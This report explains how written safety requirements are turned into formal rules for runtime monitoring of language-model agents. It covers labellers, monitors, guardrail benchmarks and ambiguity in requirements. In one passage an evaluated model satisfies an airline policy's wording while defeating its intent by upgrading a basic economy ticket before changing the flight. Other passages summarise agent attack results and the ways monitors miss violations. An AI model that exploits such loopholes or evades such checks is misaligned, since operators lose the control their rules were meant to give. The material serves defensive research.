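# How far natural-language safety requirements can be formalised for runtime checking of model outputs

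## What it means to check a model's output against a formal rule

Runtime checking means using a second program to compare a language model's behaviour with a precise rule while people are using the model. Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, take in and produce text, and many can also call outside software, for instance to look up an order or issue a refund. Companies that build products on these models need them to follow rules. A shop does not want its assistant to send out goods before the customer has paid, and a bank may want a human to authorise every transaction above $10,000. A company can also be liable for what its model writes. In 2024 Air Canada was held liable for false statements by its chatbot, and *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith, 2026) cites the case as a warning to other firms.

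People write safety rules in ordinary language, which is too imprecise for a program to evaluate by fixed steps. Someone has to translate each rule into a formula with an exact meaning, and a software component has to convert the model's text into facts that the formula can use. These two conversions preserve much more of the original intent for some rules than for others.

### The parts of a check

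A *requirement* states in ordinary language what a system must or must not do. Alamdari and colleagues give an example from customer service: "Do not ship the product until after payment is confirmed." To make this requirement checkable, an engineer first identifies its *propositions*, the basic true-or-false statements it depends on. Two are enough here. The proposition `paid` is true at the step where the payment system confirms a payment, and `ship` is true at a step where the assistant sends an order to the warehouse.

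The *specification* is the requirement rewritten in a formal language, so that a program can evaluate it. For the shop it comes to this: `ship` is false at every step before the first step at which `paid` is true. (Engineers usually write rules about order in time in a temporal logic, which has symbols for words like "always" and "until".)

The rest of the check happens while the assistant is running. The *trace* is the recorded sequence of inputs, outputs and tool calls. A *labeller*, which may be a simple parser, a trained classifier or another language model, determines which propositions are true at each step. The *monitor* evaluates the specification using those labels and reports a *verdict* of satisfied, violated or still undecided.

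| Step | What the trace records | True propositions | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The customer orders a kettle | none | undecided |
| 2 | The assistant asks for card details | none | undecided |
| 3 | The payment system returns a confirmation | `paid` | satisfied |
| 4 | The assistant sends the order to the warehouse | `ship` | satisfied |

If the assistant had contacted the warehouse at step 2, the verdict would have immediately become "violated", and no later payment could have changed it.

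Formally, the model is a function that takes the history up to step t, including the new input i_t, and returns the output o_t. The labeller maps the history (i_1, o_1, …, i_t, o_t) to the set of propositions that hold at step t, and the monitor maps the resulting sequence of sets to a verdict. The labeller needs the whole history because a single message often makes no sense alone. For example, "Yes, go ahead" may confirm a payment or an address. These definitions don't refer to the model's code or its internal numbers.

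### Runtime checking, testing and proof

Engineers test a system mostly before release, by running it on a chosen set of inputs and comparing the results with what they expected. Ahrendt, Artho and colleagues (2019) write in *COST Action IC 1402 ArVI*, a report from a European research network on monitoring, that testing is highly effective at uncovering bugs but cannot guarantee correct behaviour under all circumstances. Tests of a chatbot miss many possible inputs, because customers can type anything and the test suite includes only inputs that somebody thought of.

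A proof aims to show that a system meets its specification in all circumstances. Model checking, the main automatic method, does this by examining every possible execution of a mathematical description of the system. Let C be the set of traces that comply with the specification. Model checking tests whether every trace the system could produce lies in C, while runtime checking tests only whether one observed trace, w, lies in C, which is much easier. *A Brief Account of Runtime Verification* (Leucker and Schallhart, 2008) compares the two problems for nondeterministic finite automata, a standard, simple kind of abstract machine. Checking all traces is PSPACE-complete, so every known method can take exponential time in the worst case. Checking one trace is NLOGSPACE-complete and takes at most polynomial time.

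The larger obstacle for language models is that a proof needs a description of the system. *Watchdogs and Oracles* (Ferrando, 2025) considers it impractical to formally verify a language model before deployment, because its internal reasoning is opaque, its outputs vary and its developers keep updating it. *SoK* (Kekatos, Nestoridis et al., 2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, reaches the same judgement about whole pipelines that contain a language model. Some tools can prove properties of neural networks, but those that always reach a definite answer need exponential amounts of computation and suit only small networks.

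Runtime checking avoids the problem by treating the model as a black box. A company that rents a model over the internet can record its inputs and outputs without access to its weights or source code. However, each verdict covers only the run it came from. A month without violations is some evidence that the next conversation will comply, but it doesn't guarantee it. If the monitor checks a reply only after the customer has read it, it can record a violation but not prevent it.

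Leucker and Schallhart describe a monitor built into the finished system as "testing forever", which they say makes the method complete in a certain sense. That seems fair if "complete" means that the monitor checks every conversation that takes place, rather than every possible conversation. Ahrendt and colleagues recommend monitoring even properties that engineers have already proved, because the proof often concerns a simplified description of the system and the real implementation may behave slightly differently.

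### Three places where meaning gets lost

A monitor can evaluate its formula correctly and still give the wrong answer, because the written requirement may not fully capture what people want, the formula may not fully capture the written requirement, and the facts the formula uses may not fully capture what the model said.

A formal check can miss a breach of a policy's intent if the written policy doesn't state that intent. In an evaluation built around flight bookings, Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 worked under a policy that prohibited modifying basic economy flights but allowed passengers to change cabin class, and to change flights on every other kind of ticket. The model upgraded the passenger out of basic economy, then changed the flight. *Claude Opus 4.5*, thezvi's commentary on the model's release, quotes Anthropic's account that the model lost marks because the correct answer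 under the grading scheme was to refuse. Each step complied with the policy as written. A monitor that correctly formalised "no flight change on a basic economy booking" would have found no violation, and more careful logic would not have helped, because the broader intent was missing from the text. When Anthropic reworded the policy to say that it was meant to prevent any path to a modification, the model stopped using the loophole.

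Translating the shop's requirement into a formula introduced a different kind of flaw. Suppose the customer orders a second kettle later in the same conversation, and the assistant ships it without payment. Anyone reading the English requirement would call that a violation. But `paid` became true at step 3, and the formula only constrains what happens before that. Leucker and Schallhart discuss a rule of this form (nothing bad may happen before a program has initialised) and point out that once the awaited event has occurred, the formula is true whatever happens afterwards. The verdict therefore stays at "satisfied" when the second kettle ships. Once someone notices the problem, they can fix it by using separate propositions for each order.

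Such holes are easy to leave because a formal check will not reveal them. *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that is supposed to sort a list, with a specification that the output must be in increasing order. A program that ignores its input and returns an empty list meets that specification, since nothing in an empty list is out of order. The same study includes 182 deliberately mismatched pairs of English descriptions and formal contracts. The contracts are in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, and the checker accepted the code in all 182 cases because it compares the code only with the contract, not with the English. Kekatos and colleagues call the result of a silent mistranslation a "confidently wrong certificate", and regard it as worse than no certificate because it survives scrutiny that a bare prediction would not.

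Now suppose that the formula is right but the card payment fails. The assistant mistakenly writes "Great, your payment has gone through" and contacts the warehouse. A labeller that relies on the assistant's sentence marks `paid` as true. The monitor then reports "satisfied", which is correct for the labels it received, and the shop sends out a kettle that nobody has paid for. The proposition was supposed to stand for an event in the payment system, but the labeller accepted the assistant's claim about that event instead. *Introduction to Runtime Verification*, by Bartocci, Falcone and colleagues, distinguishes an event's name from what it denotes even for ordinary machinery. The name `temperatureLimit`, for example, might denote a sensor detecting 20°C or more. A related failure occurs when the relevant event never reaches the trace, for instance because the assistant can also ship goods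 through a tool that nobody connected to the monitor.

Alamdari and colleagues state a theorem about their monitor that applies only if the labeller is perfect, meaning that it assigns every relevant proposition and no incorrect ones. Under that condition, a verdict of "violated" guarantees that no continuation of the trace could satisfy the formula, and a verdict of "satisfied" guarantees that none could violate it.

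The same authors tested six language models as labellers on logs from AI agents in three text-based environments. Accuracy was 0.98 to 0.99 for simulated science experiments, 0.87 to 0.99 for a cooking game, and 0.77 to 0.79 for a parcel-delivery problem. On parcel delivery, the large Gemini 2.5 Pro (0.78) scored barely higher than the small Qwen 2.5 7B (0.77). These models date from 2024 and 2025, so current ones may well score higher, but the near-identical scores on parcel delivery suggest that a larger model does not always label more accurately.

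Even if a labeller gets 98% of its labels right, a trace that needs 50 labels has about a 64% chance of containing at least one wrong label (1 − 0.98^50), assuming the errors are independent. Many wrong labels would leave the verdict unchanged, but some would change it.

### From program events to free text

The methods come from runtime verification, a branch of computer science concerned with monitoring conventional software. It grew out of model checking. Its researchers date their community from a workshop in 2001, although people in other fields had long been monitoring systems under other names.

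In conventional software, the facts are relatively easy to get. An engineer who wants to know when a program ships an order can insert a line of code into the shipping function, or wrap the function so that every call also notifies the monitor. The engineer can then tell whether the function ran without having to interpret anything. Someone still has to judge which events to record, and Bartocci and colleagues count that choice as part of writing the specification. Ahrendt and colleagues also mention that system logs usually need processing before a monitor can use them.

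Free text is often hard to check against a formal rule. One requirement from Alamdari and colleagues has a customer-service assistant warmly greet the customer and give its identification number before doing anything else. A pattern match can find the number, but there is no line of code where one could attach a sensor for warmth. One must also choose what counts as a step in the trace, such as each sentence or the whole reply. The same fact can also be worded in countless ways, some of which only hint at it.

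Tool calls fall between these cases. When an assistant acts through other software, it typically sends a structured request with a function name and parameter values, which a parser can label about as reliably as an engineer could label a conventional program. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) enforces rules about the order of an agent's tool calls and proves that every execution its system ends as "safe" complies with the specification. A conversation needs more processing. TemporalGuard, a system that Kekatos and colleagues describe, treats a whole conversation as a trace and converts the messages into propositions before it checks any rule, so its verdicts depend on that conversion. For the shop, this suggests taking `paid` and `ship` from the tool records wherever possible, and reading the assistant's prose only for requirements that concern the prose.

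### Language models on both sides of the check

Language models appear in this work as the thing under observation and also as a tool for building the check. Ferrando uses the words "subjects" and "enablers". As a subject, the model is an opaque component, and the monitor's job is to make sure that its observable behaviour stays within the rules. As an enabler, a model can draft the specification. Ferrando cites work by Cohen and Peled, who produced monitors from plain-English descriptions through repeated rounds of prompting and checking. A model can also serve as the labeller, as in Alamdari and colleagues' experiments. (It could even judge the whole requirement directly, with no formula at all, which is a rival method with problems of its own.)

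These uses of a model carry different risks. A model drafts a specification once, before deployment, and an engineer can read the formula, test it on example traces and discard it. A labeller runs on every output and nobody will review each label, so it keeps introducing errors for as long as the product is in use. Ferrando argues that generating the monitor from its specification and enforcing its verdicts must remain formal, because language models hallucinate and offer no guarantees. This protects those two steps from the model's errors, but the draft formula and the labels still come from a language model, and the second kettle and the failed card payment were missed at those stages.

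## Sorting requirements by whether a machine can check them

A program can check some requirements in a written policy by comparing two numbers, while others depend on what a customer meant. It makes sense to sort the requirements before writing formulas for them, because sorting shows which ones will depend on a model's judgement.

### A sorting procedure

The procedure below draws mainly on *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026), which sorted the requirements of several AI agents (language models that act through software tools).

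1. Split compound sentences until each makes one demand, and set aside any that demand nothing of the model. "User's profile contains their email" is only information.
2. Check that every important word has a stated meaning. No program can apply "If user requests anything unsafe, do not fulfill" until someone defines "unsafe".
3. Write down what a check would have to observe in order to decide the requirement, and find the matching class in the table.
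4. Write down who or what supplies that fact. Don't take the model's word for it if a better source exists.

A requirement that depends on several facts belongs in the class of the fact that is hardest to check. "Refund more than $50 only if the customer is clearly upset" contains a simple limit, but a program can't decide whether a larger refund is allowed without judging the customer's mood.

| Class | Example for an airline assistant | What the check must observe | Who or what supplies the facts |
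|---|---|---|---|
| Format and schema | A cancellation names a ticket and a customer | The tool call | The tool's declared interface |
| Values and limits in tool calls | Refunds above $50 need approval | The amount and the approval | The call and an approval record |
| Order of events | No other tool runs until the customer has logged in | Earlier tool calls | A log of completed calls |
| Agreement with a database or written policy | Never cancel a flight that has already departed | The call and the booking | The airline's database |
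| Meaning of free text | Don't offer compensation unless the customer explicitly asks | The conversation | A classifier, a language model or a person |
| Effects on the world after the output | Wrong advice never makes a passenger miss a flight | Later events | People or later records, if anyone collects them |

Format requirements are the easiest for a machine to check. *From Natural Language Policies to Executable Obligations* (Bouchekir, Safin and Momcilovic, 2026) describes a checker for an in-car voice assistant. The checker rejects a request to open the window `FRONT` because the car's interface lists no window of that name.

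Limits are just as easy to enforce once someone has picked the number, but picking it can take considerable interpretation. Under one policy, a medical-records assistant may retrieve only what it needs. In *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026) turned this into a ban on queries for more than 50 records. They chose 50 themselves, because legitimate queries in their recordings typically asked for ten or fewer.

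To check rules about the sequence of calls, a checker needs a record of earlier calls and a way to tell which of them belong together. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) presents a checker that can restrict "earlier" to events concerning one purchase, which would have caught the shop's unpaid second kettle. *Sapien* (2026) describes permitted sequences of tool calls with an extended form of regular expressions, and passes any condition about meaning to a language-model classifier.

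Checking agreement with a record requires up-to-date data as well as a rule. The in-car policy requires the assistant, when it turns on the air conditioning, to close every window that is more than 20% open. Suppose the driver's window is 25% open, the front passenger's 100%, and the rear ones 0% and 10%. Bouchekir and colleagues' checker compares each reading with 20% and requires the assistant to close the two front windows. If the assistant has not yet read the window positions, the checker requires it to read them first.

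Some requirements about free text become easier to check when the text can be compared with a record. When the in-car assistant writes "I have closed all windows", the checker searches the log for matching actions and sends the reply back if there are none. Software still has to find the claim in the sentence, but it can use the log to determine whether the claim is true. Where no such record exists, a model or a person has to judge. *SCOPE* (2026) describes a compiler that breaks a written policy into small yes-or-no questions for a weak model. The resulting verdicts barely changed across repeated runs, whereas reasoning models changed a substantial share of theirs.

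A runtime checker can't observe an output's effects on the world, because the trace it checks ends at the output. The closest it can come is to predict them. The in-car checker estimates the state of the car after the proposed actions and marks anything it can't predict as unknown. This works for the position of a window, but no one could predict in the same way that a passenger will misread a reply and go to the wrong airport.

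### What published benchmarks ask of agents

Hong and colleagues started from benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare AI systems, because developers tune their agents to do well on them. They searched for papers from January 2022 to March 2026 and narrowed 553 candidates to 80 benchmarks that test the security or safety of agents that use tools.

Of these benchmarks, 49 (61%) state no security or safety requirement to the agent. AgentHarm, for example, tests whether an agent refuses to forge a passport but never instructs it to put safety above obedience. Another 19 (24%) give only high-level goals with undefined key terms. Five state verifiable rules for the agent in general, two state them for individual tasks, and the remaining five were unclear.

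All five benchmarks with general rules test agents that do a narrow job with a limited set of tools. This makes sense, since it is far easier to list the ways an airline assistant might go wrong than the ways a general assistant might. But the other 20 benchmarks for narrow agents have no such rules. Hong and colleagues considered writing the missing policies themselves and found that the benchmarks' own answers often conflicted. In a test of a sales assistant, the agent is supposed to refuse one request to say whether a potential customer is "qualified", on privacy grounds, but answer another that is almost the same.

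They then analysed three policies in detail. One comes from the airline part of τ²-bench, where a model acts as a customer-service agent, and one from CAR-bench, which tests an in-car assistant with 58 tools. The third is for MedAgentBench, which tests agents that work with electronic medical records. MedAgentBench has no safety policy, so the team generated one. GPT-5.2 wrote 50 requirements, and an automated hazard analysis supplied another 38.

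For each requirement, the team asked whether any of six kinds of fixed check, which they call symbolic guardrails, could enforce it. *API validation* tests a call before it runs, for instance by confirming that the ticket belongs to the customer. *Schema constraints* reject malformed output, and *temporal logic* controls the order of calls. *Information-flow control* tracks where data goes, so that details about other passengers never reach the agent. With *user confirmation*, fixed code rather than the model asks the user to confirm. *Response templates* replace the model's wording with prepared text.

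| Policy | Requirements in scope | Enforceable by fixed checks | Share of enforceable ones that API validation covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline (τ²-bench) | 51 | 42 (82%) | 81% |
| In-car assistant (CAR-bench) | 18 | 17 (94%) | 65% |
| Medical records (MedAgentBench) | 57 | 34 (60%) | 47% |
| All three | 126 | 93 (74%) | 66% |

Of the 93 enforceable requirements, 95% need only the simpler checks. The other five, all in the medical policy, need temporal logic or information-flow control. Hong and colleagues were surprised that the benchmarks' own tools often omit even basic checks. For example, the airline tool lets the model cancel a flight that has already flown.

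That leaves 33 requirements with no fixed check, which the team grouped into four themes. Some concern persona and style, such as staying neutral. Others forbid hallucination, like the rule that the airline agent must not give information that neither the user nor the tools provided. A third group depends on common sense. For example, the agent must not offer compensation unless the customer "explicitly asks", and someone has to decide what counts as asking.

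The fourth theme is following a procedure. The order of steps is usually easy to check, but the airline rule has the agent obtain the customer's details before the trip details, and those steps take place in conversation. Developers could enforce it by giving each stage to a separate agent. They could also block compensation until the customer's reply exactly matches the word "compensation". An exact match is easy to check, but it would wrongly block a customer who writes "I want something for my trouble".

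### Violations and task success

Hong and colleagues ran agents with and without the checks, and included the full policy in the agents' instructions in both cases. They counted a run as a violation if at least one check would have fired.

| Tasks and model | Runs with a violation, no checks | Task success, no checks | Task success, with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, GPT-4o | 52% | 0.36 | 0.48 |
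| Airline, GPT-5 | 20% | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| In-car, GPT-5 | 21% | 0.59 | 0.72 |
| Medical records, GPT-5 | 23% | 0.59 | 0.67 |

In the medical benchmark's original design, where the agent writes its own web requests instead of using purpose-built tools, 39% of runs broke a rule. When simulated users tried to manipulate the agent, the rate was 62% with the purpose-built tools and 78% when the agent wrote its own requests. With the checks on, the rate was necessarily zero in every setting, because the checks block exactly the calls that would count as violations. This result does not measure compliance with requirements that no check covers.

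The task success result is more informative. Task success rose in every comparison, although the rise was statistically significant only for the in-car tasks and for the medical tasks with the same tools. Hong and colleagues suggest it rose because a blocked call returns an error message explaining the problem, so the agent tries something permissible instead of finishing with a wrong result. In other systems, blocking has reduced task success. Both models are now old, and the drop from 52% to 20% between them suggests that current models would break fewer rules unprompted, though probably still some.

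### How far the 74% generalises

The figure covers agents that act through tools and already have written, verifiable rules. Only five of the 80 benchmarks have rules of that general kind. The 68 that state nothing or only a goal have no list of requirements to classify, and broad principles such as "avoid harm" hardly count toward the figure.

The share also depends on which policies are included. Without the medical policy, it is 59 of 69, or 86%. For the medical policy alone, it is 60%, even though the team had asked GPT-5.2 for verifiable rules.

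Hong and colleagues used their own judgment to decide which requirements were enforceable, and settled borderline cases by discussion. They call the result a conservative lower bound, since someone else might devise a check that they missed. This is a reasonable estimate of what is possible in principle, but in the medical experiment they built checks for only 23 of the 34 enforceable requirements. The benchmark already enforced one more, and the remaining ten needed medical knowledge the team didn't have, such as the appropriate dosage units for different drugs. Working checks therefore covered 24 of the 57 requirements in scope, or 42%. A hospital with pharmacists on staff could presumably supply the missing knowledge and cover more.

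Mondl and colleagues, who work at the company Sondera, used language models to translate the same medical policy into Cedar, a language for access rules. They found no symbolic form for four of its eight sections, which cover how the agent presents itself, frames clinical reasoning, narrates its work and refuses misuse. They also left out five privacy rules because these concern what the agent writes. Their results broadly agree with Hong and colleagues' classification, but they aren't independent confirmation, because Mondl and colleagues had access to that classification.

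The Cedar rules are much stricter than the original checks. When Mondl and colleagues replayed recorded runs, the rules blocked 94% to 100% of those in which the agent tried to write to a patient's record. They blocked 85 of 86 such runs on ordinary tasks recorded with Hong and colleagues' checks already on. Mondl and colleagues attribute the difference to broader coverage, but they didn't measure task success, and a system that stops nearly every write is of little use to a clinic. Two teams can evidently agree on which rules are checkable and still write checks that block very different sets of actions.

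Calling a requirement "enforceable" can also suggest a stronger check than the one performed. The medical policy requires the user to confirm an allergy review before the agent orders a drug. The Cedar version searches the user's earlier messages for a pattern of words such as "allergy", "reviewed" or "none". This matches the requirement as written, but it never compares the drug with the patient's recorded allergies, which is what a doctor would care about.

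Many other results in this field come from rules that researchers selected because they were checkable. *ActPlane* (2026) enforces rules for coding agents at the operating-system level. Its evaluation includes 61 rules about commands, files and tools, and excludes cases that concern only tone, style or file content. Sankar and colleagues likewise formalise only the part of each policy that a check on tool calls can enforce. These choices are sensible, but a high success rate on such a subset doesn't carry over to the whole policy.

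Finally, the share of rules in a class is a poor guide to how often agents break them. Rules that need temporal logic are rare in Hong and colleagues' count. But when Sankar and colleagues ran five small and medium-sized models on airline, retail and telecom tasks, 411 of the 1,702 calls their checker stopped were out of order, mostly because the agent acted before identifying the customer or looking up the relevant record. (Two rules stricter than the original policy accounted for 164 of them.)

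### Why an action is easier to check than a sentence

A parser can read the fields of a tool call directly, while a sentence needs interpretation. The evidence for judging a call is also harder to fake. In Sankar and colleagues' system, a planted note that the customer has already approved a payment has no effect, because text in a tool's output never counts as evidence.

Software can find a drug's name in a reply more easily than it can tell whether the reply is a recommendation, a quotation or a joke.

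In Sankar and colleagues' experiments on DTap, a benchmark of attacks against agents, their checker cut the success rate of direct attacks from 57.9% to 5.9%. It was much less effective against attacks that do their harm through the reply itself. In customer service and travel, these still succeeded in 30.2% of runs, compared with 41.0% without the checker. Five kinds of medical attack, including ones that manipulate a diagnosis or get the agent to ignore an allergy, still had success rates between 21.4% and 37.0%. These results matter for checking medical advice because the agent gives that advice in its reply.

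Even checks on actions often depend on natural-language text. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) compiles written policies into checks on tool calls, and accepts facts only from tool results and the user's messages. Among calls that change a record, the share that broke a rule fell from 66.3% to 2.6% on airline tasks and from 30.8% to 6.9% on retail tasks, measured against a separate, hand-written set of rules. Most of the remaining violations involved clauses that the compiler had not turned into a check or had not applied to the right tool.

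However, the 66.3% figure assumes that each "yes" from a customer authorises one change. If a single "yes" authorises everything the agent has just proposed, the figure falls to 36.8%. Yu and colleagues compared their hand-written rules with a language model's verdicts on 159 calls and found 77 disagreements. In 30 of these, the model was wrong about something that could be checked in the transcript, such as whether a flight had departed. Another 43 were about how to interpret the confirmation rule, which a database lookup could not resolve.

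The in-car results show a similar split. Bouchekir and colleagues' assistant succeeded in all three attempts on 70% of tasks that test whether it invents facts or abilities, but on only 40% of tasks with ambiguous requests. Each type had only ten tasks, so the gap may partly be chance. Their explanation is still convincing: code can confirm that the assistant asked a question and received a "yes", but not whether it should have asked.

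### Using a language model to do the sorting

*Towards an Agentic LLM-based Approach to Requirement Formalization from Unstructured Specifications* (Tagliaferro, Guindani and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to sort requirements, because sorting them by hand is slow. The pipeline extracts requirements from a free-text description, selects those a formal tool could verify, and translates them into formal queries. The paper tests it on three robot scenarios: a coffee delivery, a transport task in which a person guides the robot, and a factory line.

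"Verifiable" has a narrower meaning here than in Hong and colleagues' study. A requirement is verifiable if a mathematical model of the robot and its surroundings can represent it. The model has no memory, can't detect physical damage and assumes that machines never run out of supplies, so even a precise rule about damaged goods would count as unverifiable. The researchers labelled 71 requirements by hand and judged 52 (73%) verifiable. The similarity to Hong and colleagues' 74% looks like a coincidence, since the two studies defined "verifiable" differently.

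Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with the hand labels on 63 of the 71 requirements, an accuracy of 88.7%. Answering "verifiable" every time would have scored 73%. The errors were uneven:

| | Model answered "verifiable" | Model answered "unverifiable" |
|---|---|---|
| Verifiable according to the researchers | 49 | 3 |
| Unverifiable according to the researchers | 5 | 14 |

The model rarely discarded a usable requirement, but it wrongly accepted 5 of the 19 unverifiable ones. With so few cases, the true rate of this error could be quite different.

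These figures also depend on having a complete list, because the researchers gave the classifier their own hand-written requirements. When the model had to extract requirements from the descriptions itself, it missed 28 of the 71, often conditions such as a guarantee that a task finishes. It also added plausible ones that nobody had written, including a safe following distance. The classifier can't recover requirements missing from its input, so a person would still need to compare the extracted list with the original document.

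Tagliaferro and colleagues expect the later stages to catch the unverifiable requirements that the sorting misses, which seems optimistic. The verification tool will reject a query about a variable that its model lacks. But the translator might substitute a related variable that the model does have, such as a robot's arrival for an undamaged delivery. That query will compile, and only a check on its meaning could reveal the substitution.

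## Removing ambiguity and filling gaps before formalising

A requirement of a kind that programs check easily can still have several meanings. Hall and Eiers (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements*, give an example from a kidney dialysis machine, whose fluid must stay within a range of 33°C to 40°C. When a language model formalised this requirement repeatedly, one formula excluded both end temperatures, another included both, and a third included only 40°C. Only a monitor built from the first formula would report a violation at exactly 40°C. Of the machine's 64 safety requirements, 12 produced more than one formula in this way.

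Someone has to choose between the readings before a monitor can run. If the author doesn't, whoever translates the sentence will, possibly without noticing.

### Seven kinds of ambiguity

In the formulas below, ¬ means "not", ∧ "and", ∨ "or" (including both), → "if … then", ↔ "if and only if", and ○ "in the next reply". Each formula must hold for every reply.

| Kind | Requirement | First reading | Second reading | Output on which they disagree |
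|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Give the dose and the side effects if the user asks | `asks → (dose ∧ effects)` | `dose ∧ (asks → effects)` | The user hasn't asked, and the reply omits the dose |
| "If" or "only if" | If a customer asks, offer compensation | `asks → offer` | `asks ↔ offer` | An offer that nobody asked for |
| "And/or" | Offer a refund or a voucher | `refund ∨ voucher` | `(refund ∨ voucher) ∧ ¬(refund ∧ voucher)` | The reply offers both |
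| Unclear reference | If a drug interacts with a supplement, tell the user to stop taking it | `interact → stop_drug` | `interact → stop_supplement` | The reply tells the user to stop only the supplement |
| Boundary | Keep summaries between 50 and 100 words | `50 ≤ words ≤ 100` | `50 < words < 100` | A summary of exactly 100 words |
| Vague time word | If the user reports chest pain, promptly give the emergency number | `pain → number` | `pain → (number ∨ ○number)` | The assistant first asks how bad the pain is, then gives the number in its next reply |
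| Vague degree word | Say so if a cereal is high in sugar | `sugar > 20% → say_high` | `sugar > 10% → say_high` | No comment on a cereal with 15% of the recommended daily value |

The first five kinds have a few definite readings, so the author can pick one from a list. But a vague word like "high" could apply from any percentage upwards, so the author has to supply a number, which will be somewhat arbitrary for cereals close to the line. Domain experts often have a number ready. In Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2024), *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, a dietitian who read a model's phrase "likely high" asked for "high" instead whenever added sugar exceeds 20% of the daily value.

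Ambiguity is easy to miss in testing because two readings of a requirement usually agree on most outputs. For example, inclusive and exclusive versions of a 50-to-100-word limit differ only on summaries of exactly 50 or 100 words, so a test set without such a summary won't reveal the difference. It helps to construct an output on which the readings disagree and ask whoever wrote the requirement whether it is acceptable. Most people can answer that more reliably than a question about logical operators.

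### How practitioners read "if"

Many requirements have the form "if this happens, do that". *How Do Practitioners Interpret Conditionals in Requirements?* (Fischbach, Frattini and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 104 people who write, implement or check requirements in industry. Each read 12 conditional sentences: four about an automatic car door, four about aerospace systems, and four with abstract events ("If event A and event B, then event C"). For each sentence, respondents said what happens if the condition does not occur, and when the consequence follows if the condition does occur.

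The 1,248 answers to the first question split almost evenly. In 51%, respondents said that the sentence doesn't cover the case, which makes the condition only sufficient. In 46.9%, they said that the consequence does not happen, which makes the condition necessary as well. The remaining 2.1% said that it happens anyway, which the researchers took as a sign of careless reading. Years of experience made no significant difference. Knowing the subject didn't produce agreement either, since 54.3% of answers about the familiar car door treated the condition as necessary.

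Respondents also disagreed about timing. They placed the consequence at some later point in 37.1% of answers, at the same time as the condition in 29.8%, and immediately afterwards in 20.1%. In the rest, they considered time irrelevant. "While" was fairly clear, with 84 and 73 of the 104 respondents choosing "at the same time" for two of the three sentences that used it. Respondents disagreed much more about "if" and "when". When the answers to both questions are combined, most respondents agreed on a reading for only two of the 12 sentences.

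Almost all respondents worked in Germany, most were not native English speakers, and the researchers recruited them largely through personal contacts, so other groups might split differently. Still, a translator can hardly assume that everyone on a project reads "if" the same way.

The paper's formulas show that settling what the English means is only part of the work. With □ for "at every step from now on" and ◇ for "now or later", it writes "G happens at some point after F" as `□(F → ◇G)`. To make F necessary, it adds `□(¬F → ¬◇G)`. Taken literally, the second formula forbids G from any step without F onward. Suppose an error occurs at step 3 and the error message appears at step 4. Because there was no error at step 1, the second formula forbids the message that the first requires. The intended rule was presumably that no message appears before an error. A monitor built from the formula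 would be useless, though the slip doesn't affect the survey's counts.

Fischbach and colleagues recommend always stating the negative case. For the compensation rule, that means adding either "otherwise, do not offer it" or "the assistant may also offer it unprompted".

### One requirement with sixteen readings

Consider the requirement "The assistant must not give dosing advice for children without referring the user to a doctor." Its basic formula is `(dose ∧ child) → refer`, but at least four questions remain open:

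1. Does "dosing advice" include any stated dose, even one quoted from a packet, or only a recommendation to give it?
2. Are children people under 18 or under 12?
3. Must the referral be in the same reply, or does one from earlier in the conversation count?
4. Does only a doctor count, or also a pharmacist?

The answers are independent, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 readings. Four more questions of this kind would raise the number to 256.

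Suppose a father asks about his 13-year-old daughter. The assistant told him earlier to see a doctor, and now writes: "The packet says 10 ml every six hours at her age. Check with your pharmacist first." The only reading that flags this reply counts any stated dose, sets the age at 18, requires the referral in the same reply and accepts only a doctor. If any one of those answers changes, the reply passes. If the assistant instead writes "Give him 5 ml" about a four-year-old and never mentions a doctor or pharmacist, all sixteen readings flag it.

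Only the third question changes the structure of the formula. The others change what `dose`, `child` and `refer` stand for, so two engineers could write identical formulas and still disagree about the father's reply. Their disagreement would lie in the instructions for the labeller, so each proposition needs its own written definition.

The author could also choose the stricter answer to every question. Any reply that passes would then satisfy the other fifteen readings too, but the check would raise false alarms like the one about the father's reply. This doesn't work when neither answer is stricter. In the table's supplement example, telling the user to stop the drug is different advice from telling them to stop the supplement, and possibly dangerous.

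A clarified version might be:

> A *dose statement* gives an amount, frequency or maximum of a medicine for a particular person or age group, including when it quotes a label. A *child* is anyone under 18. Every reply that contains a dose statement for a child must also tell the user to check with a doctor or pharmacist before giving the medicine. This requirement does not restrict referrals in other replies.

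The father's reply passes this version. Accepting a pharmacist is a medical policy decision that attention to grammar could not have settled.

### Missing cases and conflicting rules

An ambiguous requirement gives several answers for one case, while an incomplete one gives no answer or a plainly wrong one. The clarified version is still incomplete because it has no default for a user who doesn't mention the patient's age. It also lacks an exception for emergencies, so the assistant would tell a mother to check with someone first even if her son was having a severe allergic reaction and needed his adrenaline pen at once. And its author may not have thought of a breastfeeding woman who asks about her own dose. She is an adult, but some of the medicine may reach her baby.

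People often find such gaps by looking at particular cases. In *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026), a participant scoring medical records had a criterion for blood loss and added one for age after noticing that blood loss is more serious in children.

A language model can fill a gap in a requirement with a plausible detail that nobody decided on. Roßkothen, Fuchß and colleagues guard against this in their software for rewriting engineering requirements (*On Converting Natural Language Requirements into Semi-Formal Templates Using LLMs*). If an automatic reviewer flags that a requirement lacks a specific value, the software withholds that comment from the rewriting model to avoid prompting it to invent a value, so a person still has to supply it.

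Rules can also conflict. Suppose the assistant's operator adds "Do not refer users to a professional if the leaflet answers their question." If the leaflet gives a child's dose, one rule requires a referral and the other forbids it. An SMT solver, a program that checks whether a set of logical and arithmetic constraints can all be true together, can find such conflicts. *A Short Survey on Formalising Software Requirements with Large Language Models* (Beg, O'Donoghue and Monahan, 2025) reports that a system combining a solver with a language model found 80% of the conflicts in its test with no false alarms.

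A plain consistency check can miss a conflict between two rules. The rules `child_dose → refer` and `in_leaflet → ¬refer` can both be true as long as no child's dose is in a leaflet, so the check passes. The engineer has to add the condition that a child's dose is in a leaflet for the solver to detect the conflict.

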